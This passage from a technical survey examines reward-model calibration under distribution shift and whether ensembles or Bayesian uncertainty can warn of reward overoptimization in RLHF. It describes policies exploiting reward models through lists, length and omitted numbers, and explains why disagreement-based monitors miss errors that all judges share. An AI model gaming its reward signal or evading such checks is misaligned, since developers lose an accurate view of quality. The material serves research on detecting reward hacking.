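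Training can make the function wrong even if the prompts stay the same. In the earlier example of careful and padded answers, a function fitted before training would still turn a score of 0.9 into a 90% chance after padded answers had spread and lowered the true chance to 55%. With a process reward model, the function can also give an estimate that is too low, because the true chance of success from a given step rises as the policy gets better at finishing solutions, while the score for that step stays the same.

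The obvious remedy is to refit the function on new data. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* reports results for a model moved to a new task with both the old temperature and one refitted on labelled questions from that task, so readers can see how much worse the old one fits. A developer could do the same at successive checkpoints of a training run, but each refit needs fresh labels on the current policy's responses. If people instead compared 300 of those responses with responses from the starting policy, the developer could estimate the current policy's win rate directly, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

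## Does calibration hold when prompts and responses change?

Training a policy causes a distribution shift, meaning that the reward model scores inputs that differ from those it learned from. Much of what researchers know about how such shifts affect calibration comes from classifiers, because researchers can apply shifts of known strength to inputs that are already labeled correctly.

### Recalibrated classifiers under shift

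Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blur, each at five strengths. They compared an ordinary network, a network with temperature scaling fitted on clean images, and an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. They also used Criteo's data to test a model that predicts ad clicks, and simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the input categories. The table gives ECE across all the shifted versions of each dataset.

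| Data | ECE, ordinary network | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling helped less on distorted photographs, especially where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median calibration error by about 60% and the upper-quartile error by less than 40%. On the Criteo data it made calibration worse. Ensembles did much better on both image collections, and five networks were enough for most of the gain, but ensembles didn't improve ECE on the Criteo data either.

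A temperature fitted on clean data contains no information about what a shift will do. In an extreme case from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a satellite image classifier had an ECE of 0.400 on cloudy images before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) is a large comparison on realistic shifts. It found that the best recalibration methods for single classifiers also used images unrelated to the task. Without recalibration, the best approach combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which penalizes overconfident predictions.

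### A reward model with translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran the same kind of test on a publicly available reward model built on DeBERTa, a language network that is small by today's standards. They evaluated it on pairs of summaries that people had compared, with the texts to summarize as prompts. The prompts and summaries were in English, like the reward model's training data. The researchers then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original human choices as the correct answers. They computed ECE from the model's confidence in its own pick, which avoids the problem with the order of the pair.

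| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

Translating the responses did far more damage than translating the prompts, and the results were similar in all three languages. One reason translating the prompts did less damage may be that anything the prompt alone adds to both responses' scores cancels in the margin, which is the difference between them.

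For an overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE is roughly average confidence, so the last column indicates how confidence changed. When the prompts changed, confidence fell by about 6 points and accuracy by only 2. When the responses changed, confidence fell by about 1 point and accuracy by almost 7. A developer who watched only average confidence would have wrongly concluded that the change in prompts hurt accuracy more.

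LeVine and colleagues varied the strength of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. With a 25% chance of changing each word, one sentence included "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Mildly scrambling the responses made accuracy fall faster than confidence, so ECE rose. With heavier scrambling, confidence dropped quickly, closing the gap with accuracy until ECE was lower than on the original text. Scrambling the prompts had little effect at any strength. The translated text gave results like those at a 15% chance of changing each word, where the reward model was overconfident.

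The good calibration at the far end is of little use. When both responses are close to random words, neither is better, so a model can be calibrated just by giving each a 50% chance. The researchers note that the original human choices may no longer apply to such text.

The overconfidence under mild shift is a more serious problem for a warning signal. A policy starts training with ordinary responses and changes gradually, so its first unusual responses are still fluent and differ only a little from the reward model's training data. If the reward model is as overconfident on them as it was on lightly scrambled summaries, its confidence will stay high while its accuracy falls. A warning would be most useful at this stage, because once responses look like strings of random words, anyone who reads a few can see the problem.

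It is unclear how far this carries over to real training, because the experiment used only one reward model and one task, and didn't involve a policy. Unlike random edits and machine translation, a policy is optimized for high scores, so the overconfidence could be worse than in these tests.

### New subjects and harder problems

More recently, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested a 26-billion-parameter judge model that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The company that built the model ran the tests. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers that four other language models gave to mathematics problems, then applied the same function to other subjects.

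| Subject | ECE before | ECE after the mathematics fit | Accuracy of answers first scored above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.048 | 87% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 76% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 74% |

The fit helped in every subject, but high scores remained unreliable for code and hard science. The researchers suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't detect when an unusual input will break the code. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE for code to 0.090. The researchers also repeated the procedure on a judge that was built from the same base model but used ordinary next-word probabilities. For this judge, the mathematics fit made calibration worse in all four other subjects, and ECE for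 instruction following rose from 0.199 to 0.300. Whether a recalibration transfers therefore depends on the judge as well as the size of the shift.

Changing only the difficulty of the prompts reversed the direction of the error. In the training run described earlier, this judge underestimated the probability that answers were correct by 4 to 6 percentage points. In a second run, the researchers trained the policy only on problems that it had mostly failed at the start. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Process reward models also overestimated correctness on AIME problems. In this second run, the judge still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time, and the researchers found no sign that the policy was exploiting it. A jump in calibration error during training can thus come from a harder mix of prompts, without any overoptimization.

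Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested many more transfers between subjects. They asked language models for the probability that an answer was correct, fitted a recalibration in one of eight subject areas and applied it in another. The main experiment covered eight small judges and 448 transfers. Platt scaling fitted in the old area worsened the Brier score in 34% of transfers, compared with 13% for temperature scaling fitted in the old area and 9% for a temperature fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new area. Platt scaling probably did worse because its offset depends on how often answers were correct in the old area. For preference pairs the offset is zero, so the temperature results are more relevant.

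Those results are weaker than they look because the judges started with an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Fitting a temperature on new labels lowered the score to about 0.243, so most of the improvement came from removing the judges' overconfidence. With four stronger judges, which started at 0.299, Platt scaling fitted on the old area made calibration worse in 55% of transfers.

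Good calibration on familiar data doesn't reliably predict which method will stay calibrated when the data changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared ways of estimating a model's confidence in its own answers. One version had a low ECE when the calibration and test data matched, but did worse than unadjusted token probabilities when tested on different mathematics problems.

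Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new area from unlabelled data alone. Suppose the new data consist of a single kind of answer, which is correct either 25% or 75% of the time. The answers and the judge's scores look the same in both cases, so any method must make the same prediction in both, and that prediction will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

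The proof applies to anything a developer could compute from a policy's responses without new labels, including every warning signal based only on the reward model's outputs. Such a signal may still work most of the time, but it has to rely on an assumption about how quality relates to what the developer can observe. A policy that finds a new way to score highly may break that assumption.

### Detecting unfamiliar responses

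A developer could give up on correct probabilities and only try to detect when responses no longer resemble the training data. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method from classifiers for this, the energy score. A classifier computes one raw score per class, and training raises the score of a class for inputs that look like its examples. Low scores for every class therefore suggest an unfamiliar input. For a reward model, the researchers treated the two responses as the classes:

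energy = −log(e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B)))

A higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. The method needs only the two scores, so it works without access to the training data or the network's internals.

Translated prompt-response pairs had a higher energy score than English ones 63% of the time when only the prompt was translated, 73% when only the response was, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, known as AUROC. Heavily scrambled text was easier to detect, and the energy score worked better than the model's confidence.

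These rates are too low to judge single responses, but a developer can average over many. If the energies are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, a rate of 73% means the two averages lie about 0.87 standard deviations apart. The average of 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the difference would be obvious.

However, the energy score has a flaw during policy training that the translation tests couldn't expose. The energy is roughly the negative of the higher of the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, and scores of 6 and 5 give −6.31. Optimization raises the scores and so lowers the energy, which would make the policy's responses seem increasingly familiar as it exploited the reward model. The energy also changes with the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

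### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Other detectors avoid those two flaws, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is mistaken. Detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Methods based on a classifier's outputs instead measure how unsure it is between the classes it knows, and methods based on its internal features measure how far those features are from the ones seen in training. These measures can disagree with each other and with the input's actual source.

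A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs, such as the many ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one right label. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of unknown classes, the uncertainty methods told them apart with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Reward models face the same difficulty when raters are divided between two good answers to a familiar prompt.

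Unfamiliar inputs can also look familiar to a network, because it learns only the features its task requires. The researchers trained a small network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs based on the network's features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A reward model learns what separates preferred answers from rejected ones in its training data. If confident but false answers were rare in that data, the model may have no feature that marks them as unusual.

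They found the same weakness in language. They took a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on two other collections of sentence pairs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, uncertainty methods also accepted over 95% of the unfamiliar ones from one collection and over 92% from the other. One collection, SNLI, poses the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. Accepting those examples is a mistake only if the goal is to detect unfamiliar data, whereas a warning of overoptimization needs to detect wrong scores. RLHF is supposed to produce responses that the starting policy would rarely have written, so a detector of unfamiliar text would flag improvements as well as exploits.

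Epistemic uncertainty is meant to be high where a model has seen too little data, but Li and colleagues argue that it does not solve this problem because it shrinks everywhere as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, a model would become certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish even for inputs of a completely different kind. In a test with three classes of photographs, detection based on epistemic uncertainty got worse as they added familiar training data.

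This could mislead a developer using the earlier reward model, which adds 0.2 to the score for every 100 words. Suppose the standard error of that 0.2 is 0.02. For two responses that differ by 2,000 words, the margin is then 4 with a standard error of 0.4. With a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the margin looks almost certain, but the extra comparisons don't test whether the score should keep rising at the same rate. If extra length stops helping after 300 words, the right margin is 0.6.

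This objection is strongest for simple models like the one Li and colleagues tested, which represented uncertainty only in a single linear layer on top of a fixed network. A large network can fit the same comparisons in many ways, and those solutions may disagree about responses unlike any in the data, no matter how many comparisons of familiar responses the data contains.

### Retraining for the current policy

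A developer who knows that the responses have changed can also try to adapt the reward model to them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that no network can match human preferences everywhere. Training on comparisons of the starting policy's responses finds the best fit for those responses, which is generally not the best fit for the current policy's responses, even with unlimited comparisons.

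Their remedy is importance weighting, which reuses the old comparisons but counts each according to how likely the current policy π is to produce the two responses, compared with the starting policy π₀:

weight = (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) · (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts 1.5 times. With exact weights, the weighted average loss on the old pairs equals the loss expected on pairs from the current policy, so the method requires no new labels. It assumes that the starting policy could have written everything the current one writes.

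In one experiment, researchers stopped PPO after every 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model with new weights and continued. They also measured the KL penalty from the policy at the last stop instead of the original policy. On a summarization task, a separate gold reward model scored the final policy's summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the final judgments, the rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary PPO.

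It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the weighting. Ratios for whole responses are products over many tokens, so they quickly become extreme. If two responses have 100 tokens in total and each token has become 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such pairs would dominate training. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01 and makes the comparisons count almost equally.

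An experiment with a single training run per variant suggests the same. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two. Some of the gain beyond 67.5% could come from switching to a newly trained reward model with somewhat different errors. The comparison didn't include retraining with equal weights, which would have tested this. Ackermann and colleagues didn't measure calibration either.

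Importance weights could in principle provide a calibration check during training. Afrin and Shihab prove that with exact weights, old labelled data give the correct average Brier score for new data, as long as the chance that an answer is right depends only on its content and the old data cover everything in the new data. In an artificial test that met these conditions, weighting lowered the Brier score of a recalibrated judge from 0.324 to 0.256. When the old and new data came from different real subject areas, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. A simple classifier could typically tell two areas' questions apart perfectly, so the old data contained nothing similar enough to reweight.

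Strong optimization causes the same shortage. Best-of-1,000 usually picks a response from the top 0.1% of scores. If the labelled pairs are independent samples from the starting policy, only one pair in a million would contain two such responses, and a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would probably have none.

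## Do ensembles and Bayesian reward models know when they are wrong?

Reward models that fit the same comparisons can still disagree about unfamiliar responses, and researchers use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty without new labels. They train several reward models, or approximate doing so, and measure how much the scores differ. Ensemble disagreement can warn of errors only if the models make different mistakes, because a shared mistake doesn't make their scores differ.

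### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

A full ensemble consists of K complete reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Some researchers also give each member its own random sample of the comparisons. The average score r̄ serves as the reward, and the standard deviation of the scores serves as the uncertainty:

u(x, y) = √( Σ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) )

If three members score a response 1, 2 and 3, the reward is 2 and the uncertainty is 1.

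Each member costs as much to train and run as an ordinary reward model, so cheaper versions share most of their weights. *RewardUQ* compares three of them:

- An ensemble of heads keeps one language model fixed. The model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers z, and 20 small networks each turn z into a score. A penalty keeps every head near its random starting weights, so that the heads don't become too alike.
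- An ensemble of adapters adds eight separate sets of small trainable weights to the layers of one language model. Its members can differ in how they represent the text as well as in how they score it.
- Dropout switches off a random part of the embedding just before the last layer. Scoring a response under 20 random patterns gives 20 scores from a single trained model.

Dropout requires training only one model, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* cites earlier work in which it approximated Bayesian uncertainty poorly. The paper's own method keeps a probability distribution over a few combinations of the network's weights and can draw any number of reward models from it. Its experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models.

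*RewardUQ* also includes a method with no separate members, the Bayesian linear head. It computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in z and treats the weights as uncertain. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution centred on zero. The comparisons narrow these distributions, and the uncertainty that remains about a response is

u(x, y) = √(z′ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)′ + cI

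Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and the constant c comes from the starting distribution. H adds up, over all training pairs, how much the two responses differed along each direction of the embedding. The formula divides by H, so u is small for features that often differed between the two responses and large for features that rarely did.

Suppose the embedding has only two features, length and politeness. If 99 training pairs differ by 1 in length alone, 3 differ by 1 in politeness alone, and c is 1, then H has diagonal entries of 100 for length and 4 for politeness. A response with length 1 and politeness 0 has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while one with length 0 and politeness 1 has an uncertainty of √(1/4) = 0.5. If politeness stays at 0, u grows in proportion to length, so a response with length 10 has an uncertainty of 1. An ensemble's disagreement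 needn't grow with distance from the data. AdvPO, a method for training policies cautiously, uses the same uncertainty formula.

But the formula can't account for a feature that the embedding leaves out. It also measures how much relevant training data there was, not whether the data was correctly labeled, so reversing every training label would leave u unchanged.

### Centering the scores

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and this constant may differ between ensemble members. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 5 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 0. Both models score the first response 1 point higher than the second, yet u is 2.8 for both responses. Using the lowest score for each response doesn't help either, because the lowest score then always comes from the second model, regardless of how the models rank the responses.

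Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η = 0.01

The penalty is lowest when the two scores add up to zero, which fixes the constant. Both models in the example would then give scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of penalty for its ensembles and calls it crucial but often overlooked. Comparing the members' margins instead of their scores also removes the constants.

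### Good calibration without a clear winner

*RewardUQ* turns each reward score r and its uncertainty estimate u into an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. For example, if two responses score 2 and 1, with u = 0.3 for both and β = 2, their intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6. The margin between them could then be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2, so the first response's chance of being preferred lies between 45% and 90%. An ordinary reward model would give a single figure of 73%. *RewardUQ* counts this prediction as unconfident because the intervals overlap.

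The researchers trained each kind of model on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, then tested it on RewardBench. ECE was typically below 0.1 for all four methods, which is good, but the researchers had preferred settings with an ECE under 0.05 on validation data, so the models were partly selected for low error. They also measured how far observed frequencies fell outside the predicted intervals, and this error was typically below 0.04. However, this measure penalizes only intervals that are too narrow, so a model that predicted 0% to 100% for every pair would have no error.

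To rank the methods, they counted the right predictions (T), the wrong ones (F), and the confident ones among each (CT and CF), and computed

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs. It is confident on 40 of those 80 and on 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its confident predictions are right 89% of the time, compared with 80% overall, so its uncertainty is informative, and it scores 0.34. If it were confident on all 100 pairs, it would score 0.40. A high rank therefore reflects accuracy and confidence at least as much as the ability to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones.

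The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Some of the reward models started from general Qwen3 language models, and others from Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which can't change the embedding, did much better with the preference-trained models. With general models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change it. Most earlier studies had used general models, and the researchers conclude that many could have obtained better estimates by starting from an existing reward model.

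They chose not to test any of this in reinforcement learning because the details of PPO or DPO training would have made it hard to isolate the quality of the estimates. This makes the comparison cleaner, but none of the responses came from a policy optimized against the reward models under test.

### A weak link between uncertainty and error

An ensemble can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at identifying its own mistakes. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people preferred. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, with a new, randomly initialized final layer, and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons. The ensembles' average probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

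The researchers first tested whether ensemble disagreement could reduce the number of labels needed. If disagreement identifies the pairs that would most improve the ensemble, labeling those pairs should raise accuracy faster than labeling random ones. They used a 417-million-parameter ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Selecting the pairs with the most disagreement did no better than selecting at random.

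This could have happened because the estimates were poor or because all the pairs were about equally informative. To find out which, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on the full dataset, whose probabilities they could read off exactly. They trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, then ranked test pairs by the ensemble's disagreement and by its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

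Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, which also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest training several language models from scratch or using ensembles with thousands of members. The experiment covered one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the exact correlation may not carry over to current reward models.

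### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

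The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on factual accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points. These figures would give a developer no reason to prefer one model to another.

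The models still chose different responses. Given 16 Reddit summaries, two of the largest models with the same pretraining picked the same winner 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 40% of the time. With 64 summaries, the figures were 43% and 26%. The researchers also had one model pick the winner and others score it:

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
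|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models with different pretraining reproduced only about 76% of the apparent gain, and models with the same pretraining about 89%. If the 76% figure is closer to the truth, a developer who checks a reward model against one with the same pretraining will miss more than half of the overstatement. Both percentages barely change between 4 and 64 summaries, which is what independent random error would produce. Best-of-64 sampling apparently doesn't select strongly enough to reach responses where the models' errors get worse.

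Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from where it started. Every 2,000 steps of PPO on the Reddit task, the researchers sampled five summaries per validation prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell more with a weak KL penalty. It was much lower between reward models with different pretraining. Disagreement therefore responds to the shift that a policy causes. The researchers didn't check whether agreement fell before any loss in quality, so it isn't clear whether the drop would have come early enough to serve as a warning.

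### What different pretraining adds

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies against the average score of five reward models and used a larger T5 reward model to provide the gold reward. The table shows the helpfulness results for the smallest reward models.

| KL coefficient λ | Single reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
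| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, a single reward model, an ensemble with shared pretraining and an ensemble with different pretraining perform almost equally. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first, then the ensemble with shared pretraining. The ensemble with different pretraining reaches a higher peak gold reward and loses less afterwards, but its gold reward also eventually falls. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, that ensemble was still improving at λ = 0.01, where its gold reward reached 2.65, compared with 2.25 for a single model.

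Ensembles also helped with best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries. The chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Ensembles made little difference on the factual accuracy task. The researchers think this task has a simple solution, which is to write very short summaries, and that every reward model scored these highly.

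The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. As a check, the researchers had PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences, compare responses from the policies with responses from the starting policy. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the gold model's scores did.

### Failures that every member rewarded

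The researchers also looked for changes in the policies' writing that no ensemble had prevented, using reward models of 770 million parameters with different pretraining:

- On helpfulness, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred them or not. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers from the policies trained against three of the five members, and the same was true of the policy trained against the ensemble.
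- On Reddit summaries, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, as well as the length of the longest passage they shared with the original post. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and the policies took both preferences far beyond anything in the data.
- On factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which lowers the risk of getting a number wrong. This happened with every member and with the ensemble.

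Their explanation is that an ensemble's members tend to disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but may all extrapolate the same way far from it. In the earlier example of a reward model that favours length, the correct margin between two responses that differ by 2,000 words was 0.6. If five members add between 0.19 and 0.21 to the score per 100 words, their margins for that pair fall between 3.8 and 4.2, so they differ by at most 0.4 even though all are more than 3 too high.

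Adding members doesn't solve this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider reward models drawn independently from the same training process, and policies that solve the KL-penalized objective exactly. They prove that when a policy is trained on the average score of n reward models, its gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore ends up as good as the gold reward if the process is right on average, but if the process teaches every model to overrate lists, adding models only makes the ensemble reproduce that bias more precisely. The proof also allows the gap to start very large, because the worst-case constant in the bound is about five billion for scores between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1. They didn't test ensembles experimentally.

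### Disagreement and error can move in opposite directions

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error its disagreement can reveal. They consider J judges, which may be reward models or language models that give scores. Once all the scores are on the same scale and free of prompt constants, judge j's score for a response is

rⱼ = q + eⱼ

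where q is the response's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Suppose every error averages zero over the possible responses and has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ.

The error that matters to a policy is the average error ē, because the policy optimizes the average score. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

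variance of ē = (1/J²) · (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Disagreement D is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the mean score. True quality cancels in that distance, leaving eⱼ − ē. The average of (eⱼ − ē)² over the judges equals the average of eⱼ² minus ē², so

expected D = σ² − variance of ē = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1) / J

The two quantities add up to σ², so for a given σ², a higher correlation shifts error from the disagreement, where a developer could see it, to the average score. The table gives the figures for five judges with an error variance of 1. Its last column shows J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent judges whose average error would have the same variance.

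| Correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Raising the correlation between the judges' errors from 0 to 0.8 cuts disagreement to a fifth and more than quadruples the variance of the average error. A developer who took low disagreement as a good sign would trust the worse ensemble. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges would lower the variance only from 0.84 to 0.80.

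Search makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have light tails, the judges' mean score for the best of K responses overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of ē. With K = 1,000, the bound is 1.7 for five independent judges and 3.4 for five judges with a correlation of 0.8.

Disagreement can still work as a warning if the correlation between the judges' errors stays about the same during training. With ρ = 0.4, doubling the error variance from 1 to 2 doubles both the disagreement and the variance of the average error. But if the correlation also rises to 0.8, disagreement falls from 0.48 to 0.32 while the variance of the average error rises from 0.52 to 1.68. Training a policy on the average score rewards movement in that direction, because a response that all five judges overrate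 gains five times as much as one that a single judge overrates by the same amount.

### Scores alone can't reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can fill this gap. Take any function h of the response that averages zero, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

Different combinations of quality and shared error can produce the same scores. Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble score a padded answer 0.9 and a careful answer 0.6. The padded answer may really be better, or all five models may overrate padding. Any statistic computed from the scores, such as their average, spread or correlation, is the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

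Despite this result, high disagreement between reward models is still useful because, once their scores are centered, it shows that at least one of them is wrong. Low disagreement doesn't show that they are right, since they can all make the same error.

If a developer measures quality with a stronger judge whose independent error has variance τ², that error shifts every ensemble member's estimated error eⱼ by the same amount. This raises the estimated variance of the mean error ē by τ² but doesn't change the members' disagreement, so the judge's noise looks exactly like an error that the ensemble shares. Using two outside measures with independent errors solves this, because their noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of estimates. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.63 and two gave 0.62.

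Independent measures may be hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as outside measures. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

### Audits of real judges

Afrin and Shihab audited reward models from three families, measuring their errors against another reward model that was not in any ensemble. On answers from two small language models, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 reward models with independent errors, which corresponds to an average error correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. This estimate may overstate the correlation, because noise in the outside model counts as shared error.

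Using four judges instead of one reduced how much the score overstated the quality of the top-scoring answer out of 32, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The chosen answers improved less, with their shortfall from the best available answer falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. The researchers tested only one ensemble of four, so part of the change may come from which judges they added.

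*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports even more overlap in errors among nine language models that labeled answers right or wrong instead of scoring them. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the errors on those items were the same mistake of seeing a contradiction where there was none.

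Larger models may make ensembles more informative. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which appears as disagreement between ensemble members, and an invisible part, which all members share. The two parts follow different power laws, and the visible proportion grows with model size. But this result is about language models predicting text. In a reward model, the invisible part could matter more than its average size suggests, because a policy may search for the errors that all members share.

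In another audit, Afrin and Shihab used school mathematics problems with checkable answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, although 36.7% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The ensemble of five beat single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, taking the lowest score and weighting the judges by their error correlations all came within a percentage point of the plain average, too close to tell apart. These differences rest on few correct answers, because the language model solved only about 3% of the problems on a single try.

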